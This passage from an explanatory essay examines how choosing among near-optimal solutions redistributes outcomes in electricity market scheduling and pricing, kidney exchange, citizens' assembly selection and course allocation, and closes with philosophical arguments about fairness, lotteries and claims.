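Sioshansi and colleagues then solved New England's full problem, which added buyers' bids, several kinds of reserve capacity and the transmission network. Here the objective was the total surplus of buyers and sellers, and the solver found 38 intermediate schedules before it reached the optimum of $10,873,267. The table compares five of them with the optimum. The changes are per MWh and include the compensation operators pay to units that would otherwise run at a loss.

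| Schedule | Total surplus lost | Optimality gap | Average change in a unit's surplus | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $130,141 | 1.2% | $0.44 | $3.07 |
| 17 | $13,987 | 0.13% | $0.04 | $0.32 |
| 20 | $6,768 | 0.062% | $0.20 | $5.61 |
| 34 | $111 | 0.0010% | $0.26 | $1.08 |
| 38 | $0.09 | under 0.000001% | $0.01 | $0.07 |

(The gaps here come from the totals. The published column for this problem has a percentage heading but contains fractions, so its figures look a hundred times too small.)

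Schedule 34 is about 126 times closer to the optimum than schedule 17, but its average change in a unit's surplus is about six times as large. An operator with a tolerance of 0.1% would reject schedule 17 and could accept schedule 34. The largest change, $5.61 per MWh, is in schedule 20, which is also within that tolerance.

A plant that produces 500 megawatts all day sells 12,000 MWh, so a price change of $0.26 per MWh, though small beside prices of around $60, changes its revenue by $3,120 for the day. A change of $1.08 comes to $12,960. By comparison, using schedule 34 cost the whole market only $111.

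The effect disappears at the optimum, which schedule 38 nearly matches. But an operator that narrows its tolerance slightly can't be sure that payments will move closer to those at the optimum, because schedules with nearly the same total can still differ in which units run and which unit sets the price.

### What make-whole payments repair

A price equal to the cost of the next MWh does not always cover the cost of starting a plant. If a plant costs $3,000 to start and $30 per MWh to run, and it sells 100 MWh at $50 each, it earns $5,000 but spends $6,000. Most American market operators add a make-whole payment, here $1,000, so that no plant loses money by following the schedule. Jiang and Sioshansi (2024), in *A computationally efficient approach to optimizing offers in centrally committed electricity markets*, note that customers usually pay for these payments.

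Make-whole payments also reduce the differences in surplus between schedules, because most of the units whose schedules change are close to the margin, meaning they earn about as much as they cost to run. Such a unit has zero surplus if it is off, and if it runs at a loss, the payment brings its surplus back to zero. Without compensation, one of the two units with identical offers ran and was $90.70 per MWh worse off than the other, which did not run. With compensation, they were equal. In the simplified problem, the payments removed every difference between the optimum and the last four intermediate schedules, and left differences of at most $0.02 per MWh in the first.

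Make-whole payments helped less with the eleven schedules from Lagrangian relaxation. The average change in a unit's daily surplus fell from between $1,261 and $1,806 to between $845 and $1,225. The largest change in each schedule, between $23,556 and $33,641, did not fall, because the units with those changes were earning much more than they would have under the optimum. A make-whole payment covers losses, but it does not take back a windfall or replace a profit that a unit missed because the solver left it out of the schedule.

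The payments can also hide an error that consumers pay for. The unit that the optimal solution left off broke even when it ran, but only because it received up to $14,486 in total.

### Fifteen generators and two prices

Sioshansi and colleagues concluded that these problems would remain in any centrally scheduled market whose operator could not reach the optimum. Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, in *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, found that the size of the problems depends mainly on how the operator sets prices. Their example has fifteen generators of three types and a single hour with demand just above 225 MWh.

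| Type (five of each) | Possible output | Cost per MWh | Profit at a price of $25 | Profit at a price of $15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 MWh or nothing | $15 | $250 if it runs, $0 if not | $0 either way |
| 2 | 0 to 25 MWh | $10 | $375 | $125 |
| 3 | 0 to 25 MWh | $25 | $0 | $0 |

The cheapest schedule runs all five type 2 generators, which together supply 125 MWh, and four type 1 generators, which together supply 100 MWh. A type 3 generator supplies the tiny remainder. Any four of the type 1 generators will do, so there are five optimal schedules.

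Under the standard method, the operator fixes the on-or-off decisions and sets the price at the cost of one more MWh. The running generators of types 1 and 2 are already at full output, so the extra MWh would come from type 3, and the price is $25. Each type 1 generator that runs makes $250, and the fifth makes nothing. Switching between optimal schedules moves $250 from one owner to another, even though both schedules have an optimality gap of zero.

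The alternative is to calculate the price as if generators could be partly on. An extra MWh could then come from a fraction of the fifth type 1 generator, at $15. At that price, type 1 generators earn no profit whether or not they run, so their owners don't mind which ones the operator leaves out. Type 3 needs a tiny make-whole payment for its tiny output. The actual schedule does not change, because the operator uses the fractional version only to calculate prices.

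At the lower price, the type 1 generators all do equally well because none makes a profit. Consumers' bill falls from $5,625 to $3,375, and the five type 2 generators lose $250 each. So owners who dislike an arbitrary choice of schedule might still prefer the standard price.

The price also affects how owners bid. Most American markets let an owner declare that a generator will run regardless of the schedule. At $25, a type 1 owner could secure the $250 by doing this. If all five did, type 2 generators would have to cut back, and the price would fall to $10, below the cost of type 1. The owners therefore have to guess what the others will do, and Eldridge and colleagues calculate that the resulting equilibrium raises the expected cost of the schedule by 1.4%. At $15, owners have nothing to gain, and the equilibrium involves no strategic bidding. The case for accepting an approximate solution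 rests partly on the premise that people behave the same under it, and the market's pricing rule affects whether they do.

### Why a fixed price limits the damage

The fractional price depends on the offers and on demand, but not on which schedule the solver finds. This removes the larger of the two effects a near-optimal schedule can have on payments, since a price change affects every running unit. The schedule can still switch a unit on or off, but near-optimal schedules differ mostly in units close to the margin. The fractional price is usually close to what those units cost to run, so they gain or lose little.

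*Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment* (Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, 2018), an earlier version of the work, shows how much the pricing method can affect what consumers pay. It used data from PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, for a summer day with 1,011 generators, and compared 100 schedules within 0.1% of the optimum, each costing about $29.5 million. The most expensive schedule cost $28,324 more than the cheapest. Under standard pricing, consumers' total energy payments ranged from $48.2 million to $55.9 million, a spread about 270 times as large. Under fractional pricing, they were $53.7 million for every schedule.

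The later article proves a limit on how much money can move. It defines redistribution as the sum of the absolute changes in every generator's profit and in consumers' surplus, compared with the optimal schedule. Let z be the cost of the chosen schedule, z* the cost of the optimal one, and R the cost of the fractional schedule, which is never higher than z*. The argument, slightly simplified, runs as follows:

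1. At a fixed price, each generator has a schedule that would be best for its owner, and the profit from it does not depend on what the operator chooses.
2. Under the operator's schedule, a generator may earn less than this. Summed over all generators, these shortfalls are at most z − R.
3. Under the optimal schedule, they are at most z* − R. The generators' profits in the two schedules can therefore differ by at most (z − R) + (z* − R) in all.
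4. The same limit applies to the change in consumers' surplus.

Redistribution is therefore at most 2(z − z*) + 4(z* − R). An operator that doesn't know z* can use the slightly looser limit 2(z − B) + 4(z − R), where B is the solver's lower bound on the cost. If a schedule costs $1,000,000, the lower bound is $999,000 and the fractional schedule costs $998,000, then at most $10,000 can be redistributed, which is 1% of the schedule's cost.

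Losses and gains cannot cancel in this sum, so no single owner can lose more than the same $10,000. A small gap in total cost does not limit each owner's loss in this way. The limit is useful only when R is close to z*, which depends on how accurately the fractional model represents real generators. It also measures losses against the payments under the optimal schedule at the same price, which an owner may already consider too low.

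Paying every generator its full shortfall would make each owner's profit the same under every schedule, and consumers would bear the exact cost of the solver's error. Operators do not do this, partly because the payments could be large and could go to plants that never ran. In the PJM case, over 40% of generators would have qualified for a payment under fractional pricing.

### How the pricing methods compare

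Eldridge and colleagues tested four ways of calculating prices on twelve versions of a standard 96-generator system and four versions of the PJM market from 2009. The solver had up to 1,000 seconds for each, and they kept every schedule it found within 0.1% of the best. The table gives the average redistribution as a share of total system cost.

| On-or-off decisions in the price calculation | 96-generator system | PJM |
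|---|---|---|
| Fixed as in the chosen schedule (standard) | 10.1% | 0.80% |
| Scheduled generators may be partly on | 25.1% | 0.48% |
| Any generator may be partly on, accurate constraints | 0.12% | 0.01% |
| Any generator may be partly on, looser constraints | 2.28% | 0.02% |

Under standard pricing, schedules within 0.1% of the best redistributed an average of 10.1% of system cost in the smaller system. The partial fix in the second row increased redistribution because its prices still depend on the schedule. With fully fractional prices and accurate constraints, redistribution was at most about a tenth of the proven limit. In the PJM tests, consumers' energy bill averaged 1.76 times system cost under both this method and the standard one.

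A small subset of owners had the largest changes in profit, and in the 2018 tests the least profitable generators had the most variation relative to the size of their profits. Whatever the pricing method, small plants also risk being left out of the schedule, because the solver may stop without including a plant that would save the system less than the tolerance, which was about $29,000 a day in the PJM case. Jiang and Sioshansi cite a 2012 study that found the largest effects on plants with the most flexible output. Gains and losses are less likely to cancel out over a year if the same kinds of plant keep being affected.

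An owner who loses out may never find out, since the optimal schedule remains unknown. Eldridge and colleagues wrote in 2018 that an owner could argue that the operator's choice was arbitrary, but that nobody had yet done so in legal proceedings. They could not tell whether this was because the claim would be weak or because owners did not know what they had missed.

Fractional pricing remains an unsettled remedy. More generators would earn more by departing from the schedule at the fractional price than at the standard price (43% against 13% in the PJM case), although their total gain would be about 25% smaller. MISO allows offline generators to set prices only in narrow circumstances. In much of Europe and Australia, each owner, rather than a central operator, decides when its plants run, but Jiang and Sioshansi's examples show that this can raise system costs.

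The remedy also depends on the owners wanting only money, so that a price can make them indifferent to whether their generators run. The clinic has no price that would make A indifferent to treatment.

### Tolerances in 2025 and 2026

Operators still stop the solver early. *Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* (2024), by researchers at Argonne and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories and the University of Tennessee, reports that they often accept gaps of 0.1% or 0.001% and calls the choice among the acceptable schedules random. The study examines how that choice affects owners' revenues under various pricing schemes. In the New England results, the first schedule within 0.1% of the optimum changed a unit's surplus by $0.19 per MWh on average, and the first within 0.001% changed it by $0.24. These figures suggest that a tighter tolerance need not reduce the effect on surplus.

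Two papers from 2026 take the same approach for granted. *Warm-Startable Progressive Integrality Outer-Inner Approximation for AC Unit Commitment with Conic Formulation* sets a tolerance of 0.01% in its tests and notes that industry usually wants a near-optimal schedule within a limited time. *PowerMarketJax*, a set of simulated markets for training learning agents, describes settling the schedule first and then calculating prices with it fixed as common practice. This method moved the most money in the PJM tests.

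Learned programs may make the gaps larger. Pramita and O'Sullivan trained a program to imitate a solver's schedules for a model of the Irish system with 51 generators, improved it by trial and error, and let it fix the on-or-off decisions it was most confident about. The solver then finished 3.8 to 8.5 times faster. Its schedules typically cost 0.10% to 0.25% more than the best known, and 1.1% more in the worst case. An earlier program that won a competition on the same data was about 21 times faster, with an average gap of 0.48%. Researchers usually judge such programs by total cost and feasibility, and neither measure would show whether a faster program had changed which owners were paid.

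## Scarce places, where the choice among good solutions decides who is served

Two kidney transplant plans with the same number of transplants can treat different patients. A price can make the owner of a power plant indifferent between schedules, but no price can make a patient who needs a kidney indifferent to being left out. A kidney cannot be divided among patients, and almost every country forbids buying one.

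### Swapping donors

*Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (Chang, Khare and Shmoys, 2026) reports that more than 90,000 people in the United States were waiting for a kidney in 2025, and that most people wait three to five years for one from a deceased donor. Some patients have a relative or friend who is willing to give a kidney but not a medical match. Exchange programmes let such patient-donor pairs swap donors. In a cycle of two pairs, each donor gives to the other's patient. In a cycle of three, the first donor gives to the second patient, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

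All the operations in a cycle have to happen at the same time, because otherwise a donor could back out once their own patient had a kidney. Each additional pair needs another operating room and surgical team, so programmes usually limit cycles to two or three pairs. Roth, Sönmez and Ünver (2007) found in *Efficient Kidney Exchange* that allowing three-way cycles adds substantially to the number of transplants, while longer cycles add less.

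A chain starts when a donor who has no patient of their own gives a kidney to a stranger. The stranger's own willing donor then gives to the next patient, and so on. The operations can be weeks apart, because if somebody backs out, the next pair still has its own donor to swap. *Kidney Exchange and the Alliance for Paired Donation* estimates that such chains raised the number of exchange transplants by more than 10%, and the percentage of the hardest-to-match patients who received a transplant by more than 50%.

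The usual objective is the largest number of transplants. If only two-way swaps are possible, a fast exact method exists. With three-way cycles the problem is NP-hard, and even listing the possibilities is difficult. In a pool of 10,000 pairs, there could be as many as 333 billion three-way cycles. Abraham, Blum and Sandholm (2007), in *Clearing Algorithms for Barter Exchange Markets*, solved simulated pools of this size exactly with a method called column generation:

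1. Start with a small collection of cycles and find the best plan that uses only those, allowing fractions of a cycle.
2. Read off a price for each pair, which is roughly what the plan would gain from having a second pair just like it.
3. Look for a cycle that provides more transplants than the prices of its pairs add up to, and put it in the collection.
4. Repeat until no such cycle exists. The plan is then the best over all cycles, including the billions that the program never listed.

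If the result contains fractions of cycles, branch and bound removes them. So a kidney exchange operator usually cannot argue that the optimum is too hard to compute.

### Equal totals, different patients

Kidney exchange plans that achieve the largest possible number of transplants can serve different patients. *Individual Fairness in Kidney Exchange Programs* (Farnadi, St-Arnaud and colleagues, 2021) lists the optimal plans for simulated pools based on American and Canadian data. American pools of 70 pairs had an average of 788,673 optimal plans. Many of these differ only in who gives to whom, but they still included 10,953 different sets of patients. Some programmes add further criteria, such as the number of cycles in a plan, but an average of 42,478 plans remained tied. The true figures may be higher, because the computer search could not list every plan within 30 minutes for about half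 the larger pools.

Programmes normally carry out the first optimal plan the solver returns. Farnadi and colleagues tried changing the solver's random seed and got the same plan, so rerunning it would leave out the same patients. In the larger pools, the worst-placed patients had a close to zero chance of being selected. Drawing a plan at random from the optimal ones raised that chance considerably without reducing the number of transplants.

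Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues (2023), in *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences*, show how to find the patients whose treatment depends on which optimal plan is chosen. For each patient in the solver's plan, the program finds the best plan without them, and for each patient outside it, the best plan with them. If the total stays the same, that patient is in some optimal plans but not others. In pools of 70 pairs, this was true of 29.5 patients on average, or 42% of the pool.

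Demeulemeester and colleagues also give a small example in which a school has three places and five applicants, two of whom are twins who will come only together. The school can fill its places with the twins and one of the other three (three ways), or with all three others. Two leading commercial solvers, Gurobi and CPLEX, both always chose the three single applicants, whatever order the applicants were listed in, so the twins would never get in, "for no clear reason".

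The school could draw among the four solutions by giving each the same chance. It could also put the applicants in random order, counting the twins as one, and let each in turn rule out the remaining solutions that exclude them, unless none would be left. Or it could choose the probabilities that maximize the lowest chance any applicant has of getting a place, which here means 40% for the solution that admits the three singles and 20% for each of the others.

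| Method | Chance for the twins | Chance for each single applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Solver's default | 0% | 100% |
| Equal chance for each solution | 75% | 50% |
| Random order of applicants | 50% | 67% |
| Highest possible lowest chance | 60% | 60% |

The last method is the first step of leximin, which raises the lowest chance as far as possible, then the second-lowest without reducing the lowest, and so on.

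In almost all kidney pools of 70 pairs, shuffling the order in which patients entered the solver gave the worst-off patient less than 5% of the highest minimum chance achievable. Drawing each optimal plan with equal probability also fell below 5% in 30 of 50 pools. Farnadi and colleagues had found that equal draws performed well, but Demeulemeester and colleagues stopped after listing 1,000 plans, which may explain part of the difference. Giving patients priority in a random order always reached at least 40% of the highest achievable minimum.

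A fair lottery takes little computing time. For 70 pairs, finding one optimal plan took 0.03 seconds, finding out whose treatment depended on the plan took another second, and computing the leximin lottery took 1.7 seconds more. Since a programme may run its software only every few weeks, computing time isn't a plausible reason to forgo the lottery.

Real programmes run repeatedly as new pairs arrive, so simple methods may work better than they appear to in a single run. Chang and colleagues simulated a pool over time and found that a fairness objective can shorten waiting times, but that shuffling the pairs before each run did about as well.

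### The cost of including hard-to-match patients

A lottery over optimal plans cannot help a patient who is in none of them. Highly sensitised patients, whose immune systems would reject most donors' kidneys, are especially likely to be left out. *Scalable Robust Kidney Exchange* (2018) observes that most programs that maximise the number of transplants marginalise these patients.

Farnadi and colleagues measured how many kidney transplants would be lost by treating as many hard-to-match patients as possible. In American pools of 70 patient-donor pairs, the share of these patients who got a transplant rose from 46% to 58%, while the average number of transplants fell from 24.33 to 23.67. In pools of 60 pairs, the share rose from 44% to 49% and the number of transplants didn't fall. The loss is not always so small. *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application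 to Kidney Exchange* (2017) shows that two earlier rules for favouring such patients can fail unpredictably and lose an arbitrarily large share of the total, and it proposes a rule that avoids this.

Chang and colleagues use four pairs to show why fairness can reduce the number of transplants. Pairs 1 and 2 can swap, and pairs 2, 3 and 4 can form a three-way cycle, but pair 2 can take part in only one of these.

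| Rule | Chance of choosing the two-way swap | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patients 3 and 4 | Expected transplants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most transplants | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Leximin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Largest product of the four chances | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 2.67 |

They also prove that if cycles may have at most three pairs, a programme can include any patient who belongs to a possible cycle and lose at most three transplants. The worst case is a patient whose only cycle needs two partners, each of whom is in a different three-way cycle in the optimal plan. Breaking both cycles loses six transplants, and the new cycle provides three. In the simulations by Farnadi and colleagues, giving up one transplant was enough to include 98% to 99% of the patients in pools of 70 in some plan, and giving up three was enough to include everyone.

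An operator can therefore use its tolerance to give more people a chance of being served. Demeulemeester and colleagues do this by drawing at random from all solutions within a chosen percentage of the optimum. Without that limit, a lottery might include very poor plans. Demeulemeester and colleagues say this can happen under the method of St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2022), which draws from all feasible plans and scores the lottery as a whole on a combination of transplants and fairness.

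Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, trace the case for helping the worst-off first to the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls argued that people who had to agree on a policy without knowing their own position in society would accept being worst off only if every other policy would have left them even worse off. Chen and Hooker extend the argument to the second-worst position and so on, which gives leximin, but they do not think its priority should hold however much total benefit is lost. Their formula gives priority only to people whose benefit is within a set distance Δ of the lowest. It maximises total benefit when Δ is zero and gives leximin when Δ is large.

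### Panels that meet the quotas

A citizens' assembly is a panel of randomly chosen people who discuss a question of public policy. Two Irish assemblies led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. Organisers send out thousands of invitations, typically 2% to 5% of recipients volunteer, and software picks the panel from them. Some groups, such as graduates, volunteer more often than others, so the panel has to meet quotas, such as 19 to 21 women among 40 members. Deciding whether any possible panel meets a given set of quotas is NP-hard.

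The older software described in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) added one person at a time, choosing at random among the volunteers who seemed unlikely to cause a broken quota later, and accepted any panel that met all the quotas. This is satisficing as Simon described it, with a separate standard for each component. All valid panels are equally good to the organisers, so they lose nothing by taking the first one, but the volunteers have very different chances of being on it.

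LEGACY is a program of this type that the British Sortition Foundation had used. Flanigan and colleagues ran it 10,000 times on the data from each of ten real assemblies and compared it with their own program, LEXIMIN, which computes a leximin lottery over valid panels. The table shows five of the ten assemblies.

| Organiser | Volunteers | Places | Average chance | Lowest chance under LEGACY | Lowest chance under LEXIMIN |
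|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation (largest) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Sortition Foundation (another) | 312 | 35 | 11.2% | at most 0.32% | 6.7% |
| Healthy Democracy, US | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | at most 0.09% | 5.1% |
| Nexus, Germany | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP, Canada | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

A volunteer with a 0.03% chance would have to join the pools of more than 3,000 such assemblies to expect a single place. Across the ten assemblies, between 13% and 56% of volunteers had a lower chance under LEGACY than anyone had under LEXIMIN. The chances always add up to the number of places, so LEXIMIN raised these volunteers' chances by lowering those of people with higher chances, and no assembly lost a seat.

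The volunteers who did worst under LEGACY were those with several characteristics that were too common in the pool. Suppose that 60% of volunteers are graduates and 60% are over 55, while the quotas ask for about 30% of each. Both groups are then about twice as common in the pool as on the panel, and a graduate over 55 belongs to both. Even if such people volunteer more often, Flanigan and colleagues calculate that this can't make up for their lower chance of selection. The average chance was typically more than a hundred times the lowest, and nobody can volunteer a hundred times as often as a person who does so 2% of the time.

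By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation had used LEXIMIN to choose more than 40 panels. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues turned the program's lottery into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and lottery machines drew the three digits in public. Each volunteer could count how many of the panels included them.

### What leximin leaves open

*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that leximin is easy to manipulate because it raises low chances of selection without regard to high ones. Someone who falsely claims to belong to a group with few volunteers can get a very high chance. Minimising the highest chance instead removes most of this advantage but often leaves many people with no chance. A newer rule called GOLDILOCKS aims to keep chances from being too high or too low.

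de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, tested these programs on 86 real assemblies. They also built their own, MAXENTROPY, which gives every valid panel the same chance. Its result is what an organiser would get by drawing people at random, checking the quotas, and starting again until a draw passed, but it gets there much faster. All four programs produced results for 47 of the assemblies.

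| Program | Lowest chance (average) | Lowest chance (median) | Highest chance (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEGACY | 2.1% | 0.1% | 87.6% |
| MAXENTROPY | 3.4% | 0.8% | 90.9% |
| GOLDILOCKS | 7.7% | 5.0% | 95.8% |
| LEXIMIN | 8.0% | 5.2% | 97.5% |

Treating all panels alike still gives people unequal chances of serving, as the example of the twins also shows. But MAXENTROPY has an advantage that individual chances do not capture. Many different lotteries can produce the same individual chances, and which of these LEXIMIN and GOLDILOCKS choose is an accident of how they are implemented. Their lotteries contain only a few panels, so two volunteers may be certain to serve together, or certain never to. The panels also include less varied combinations of characteristics. De Azevedo and Gölz therefore wrote a second program, which takes the individual chances from LEXIMIN or GOLDILOCKS and finds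 the most random lottery that produces them. With LEXIMIN's chances, the program finished for 48 of the 86 assemblies.

Some parliaments now have permanent citizens' assemblies whose members change over time. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) proposes methods that give everyone in the population the same chance of serving across the series of panels, while keeping each panel representative.

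### Building a lottery one solution at a time

LEXIMIN uses column generation, as the kidney program does, to avoid listing all the valid panels, but it adds whole panels instead of cycles. The school with the twins shows how this works, with T standing for the twins and a, b and c for the single applicants. At each step, the program finds the lottery over the solutions on its list that makes the lowest chance of a place as high as possible. It then gives weights that add up to 1 to the applicants who keep the lowest chance from rising, and searches for the solution with the highest total weight.

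| Solutions on the list | Best lowest chance | Weights | Heaviest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 0 | T: 1 | Ta, with 1 |
| abc, Ta | 1/2 | T: 1/2, b: 1/4, c: 1/4 | Tb, with 3/4 |
| abc, Ta, Tb | 1/2 | T: 1/2, c: 1/2 | Tc, with 1 |
| abc, Ta, Tb, Tc | 3/5 | T: 2/5, a, b and c: 1/5 each | all tie at 3/5 |

The program stops when no solution weighs more than the lowest chance its current lottery gives anyone. No other lottery can then have a higher lowest chance. In any lottery, the weighted average of people's chances equals the average weight of the solutions it draws. The lowest chance is at most this average, which is at most the weight of the heaviest solution. For example, if no solution weighs more than 3/5, no lottery can give everybody more than a 3/5 chance.

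For leximin, the program then fixes the chances that it cannot raise any further and repeats the procedure for everyone else. With n people, any lottery can be replaced by one that uses at most n + 1 solutions and gives everyone the same chances. The search for the heaviest solution is the original problem with different benefits, so the operator can use its existing solver. On a laptop, LEXIMIN took 9 seconds for a pool of 250 volunteers and 67 minutes for the pool of 1,727.

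If the clinic flips a fair coin to decide whether to treat A and B or C and D, each of the four applicants has a one-half chance of treatment. The expected total is 98.5, half a point below the optimum. No lottery could give everyone more than a one-half chance, because the four treatments take 20 hours and the clinic has 10. The clinic can give C and D a chance only if it is willing to treat a group whose total is slightly below the optimum.

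Under the even draw, A has an expected benefit of 30 and B only 19.5, even though their chances are equal. If the clinic wanted to make the lowest expected benefit as high as possible with these two groups, it would choose A and B with a probability of about 55%, which gives B and D an expected benefit of 21.5 each.

### When the solver can only approximate

Finding the heaviest solution exactly may be too hard. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an approximate solver always reaches at least a share α of the highest total, it can be used to produce a lottery that is leximin to within the same factor α.

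The solver's guarantee has to hold for every way of weighting the people, which makes it much stronger than a guarantee about a single total. For the lowest chance, the argument runs as follows:

1. Let p be the highest lowest chance that any lottery can achieve. For any weights that add up to 1, the heaviest solution then weighs at least p.
2. The solver therefore always finds a solution that weighs at least αp.
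3. Suppose that no lottery over the solver's solutions gave everybody a chance of at least αp. Then, by the duality theorem of linear programming, there would be weights under which all of those solutions weighed less than αp.
4. But for those weights the solver would return a solution that weighed at least αp, which is a contradiction.

The modified greedy rule from the first section guarantees at least half the best total, whatever the benefits are. A lottery built with it would guarantee each of the clinic's applicants at least a 25% chance, compared with 50% for an exact solver and 49.5% for the rounding method with a 1% tolerance. Hartman and colleagues apply the same idea to giveaway lotteries for events that groups want to attend only if every member can come. The loss is larger for some other problems. When people get diminishing returns from a bundle of goods, no fast method can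 guarantee more than about 63% of leximin unless P equals NP.

The definition gives the worst-off the strongest protection. A lottery counts as approximately leximin if its chances, sorted from lowest to highest, are at least as good in the leximin order as the best lottery's chances multiplied by α. Suppose the best chances for three people are 20%, 80% and 80%, and α is 0.9. Multiplying by α gives 18%, 72% and 72%. A lottery that gave all three people 19% would pass, because its lowest chance is above 18% and the leximin order compares the other chances only to break a tie. The guarantee would still hold if the second and third people lost about three-quarters of their chances, although the algorithm need not produce anything so bad.

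### Courses, where the error falls on class sizes

Business schools must divide seats in popular courses among students, usually without letting them pay for the seats. In *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (2011), the economist Eric Budish proposed giving students nearly equal budgets of artificial money and setting a price for each course. Each student gets the best schedule they can afford, and the prices should match the number of students in each course to the number of seats.

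With exactly equal budgets, such prices may not exist. Suppose two students each need two of four courses, and each course has one seat. Both students want the star course above all, then the good one, the fair one and the poor one. Whatever the star course costs, either both can afford it or neither can. But if one student has 101 units and the other 100, prices of 101, 60, 40 and 0 work. The first student buys the star course and the poor one, and the second buys the good one and the fair one.

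Budish proved that budgets as close to equal as anyone likes are always enough if the school accepts a small mismatch between students and seats. The mismatch is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in each course. With M courses and at most k per student, it is at most ½√(2kM) when M is at least 2k. For 50 courses and five per student, the limit is about 11, which could mean 11 extra students in one course or an error of one or two in every course. The limit does not grow with the number of students, so in a large school it is a tiny share of the seats.

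The approximation comes with an individual guarantee. A student may prefer another student's schedule, but the preference disappears if one course is removed from it. The proof needs only the prices and the budgets:

1. Suppose Eve would still prefer Finn's schedule of k courses after losing any one of them.
2. She buys the best schedule she can afford, so each of the k shortened schedules must cost more than her budget.
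3. Adding up the k shortened schedules counts every course k − 1 times. Finn's full schedule therefore costs more than k/(k − 1) times Eve's budget.
4. With five courses, that is 1.25 times her budget. If budgets differ by less than 25%, Finn could not have paid for it.

This argument doesn't require the courses to be exactly full. An error in the number of seats may mean the school needs a larger room, but no student loses the guarantee. Budish also proved a second guarantee, that each of N students gets a schedule at least as good as the worst one they would have if they divided all the seats into N + 1 schedules as evenly as they could.

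The Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania adopted a version of the method in 2013 for about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses. Budish, Cachon, Kessler and Othman describe it in *Course Match* (2017). Finding suitable prices is itself a hard problem, and Course Match uses a heuristic search that solves billions of small optimisation problems, one for each student at each set of prices it tries. Because classrooms cannot take extra students, the program then raises the prices of overfull courses until everybody fits. This leaves some seats empty, which the program offers to students with slightly larger budgets.

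The guarantee against envy still holds after prices rise, because all students face the same prices, but it does not determine who gets the star course. In the small example, a difference of one unit of artificial money determines that, and the school assigns such differences at random.

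## When an uneven error wrongs the person who bears it

Unlike Wharton, the clinic does not give its applicants a random draw. Its solver came to C and D first, found a total benefit of 98 and stopped, so A and B go without treatment. Treating them instead would have brought the total to 99, so the clinic has lost very little. Whether it has wronged A is a separate question, and there is a short argument for each answer.

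### Two arguments about A

The argument from the total goes like this:

1. The four treatments need 20 hours and the clinic has 10, so somebody has to go without.
2. The clinic's choice brings nearly as much total benefit as any choice could.
3. A clinic that uses its hours nearly as well as possible has given its applicants all that it owes them.
4. So the clinic has wronged nobody.

The argument from complaint starts with A:

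1. A has a claim to treatment at least as strong as C's or D's.
2. The clinic treated C and D and left A out.
3. It did so because its solver came to C and D first, which has nothing to do with the strength of anyone's claim.
4. A clinic wrongs a person if it passes them over for people with no stronger claim, for no reason that bears on those claims.
5. So the clinic has wronged A.

The argument from the total excuses too much. Suppose a scheduler who dislikes A has both schedules on the screen and picks C and D out of spite. Somebody still had to go without, and the total is still 98, so by that argument the scheduler did nothing wrong either. Its defenders can answer that spite is a separate wrong, but that concedes that a clinic can wrong an applicant while reaching a nearly perfect total. They then have to explain why a solver's search order is any better a reason than spite.

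The argument from complaint has the opposite fault, because it implies that even the best schedule wrongs someone. Suppose the strength of a claim depends on the expected benefit, which is 60 for A, 50 for C, 48 for D and 39 for B. The best schedule treats A and B, because B's four hours fit beside A's six, and it passes over C and D, who would each gain more than B. If the solver had found this schedule, C could have made the same complaint that A makes now. When two claims are exactly equal, no reason that bears on the claims can separate them, so by this argument even a coin toss would wrong the loser.

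A still has a more modest complaint after this reply. A can accept that the clinic had to leave somebody out, and that claims alone could not determine whom, yet object to having had no chance of being included.

### Claims and chances

The philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, set out mainly in papers from 1984 and 1990, explains why a chance should matter. For Broome, a claim is a reason to give someone a good that is also a duty owed to that person. Claims can come from need, merit, a debt of gratitude or other sources, and fairness requires that they be satisfied in proportion to their strength.

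Broome's account makes fairness entirely comparative, as Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*. If two patients have equal claims to a single dose of medicine, a doctor who throws the dose away treats them with perfect fairness. The doctor should obviously use it, because claims should also be satisfied, but Broome treats that requirement as separate from fairness and able to outweigh it. A lottery is a compromise in which only one patient gets the dose, but the doctor treats the two equally in one respect by giving them the same chance. Piller stresses that the chance is not a substitute for the medicine, though some critics have assumed Broome meant that it is.

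How much benefit to give up for a fair draw is a matter of judgement. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, considers a choice between saving one person and saving five. He thinks that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that one should save the five without tossing it. The coin would save three people on average, two fewer than saving the five. At the clinic, tossing a coin between the two schedules would lose, on average, only half a unit of benefit out of 99. The argument from the total therefore gets weaker as the two totals get closer, because giving A a chance sacrifices less benefit and giving A none becomes harder to justify.

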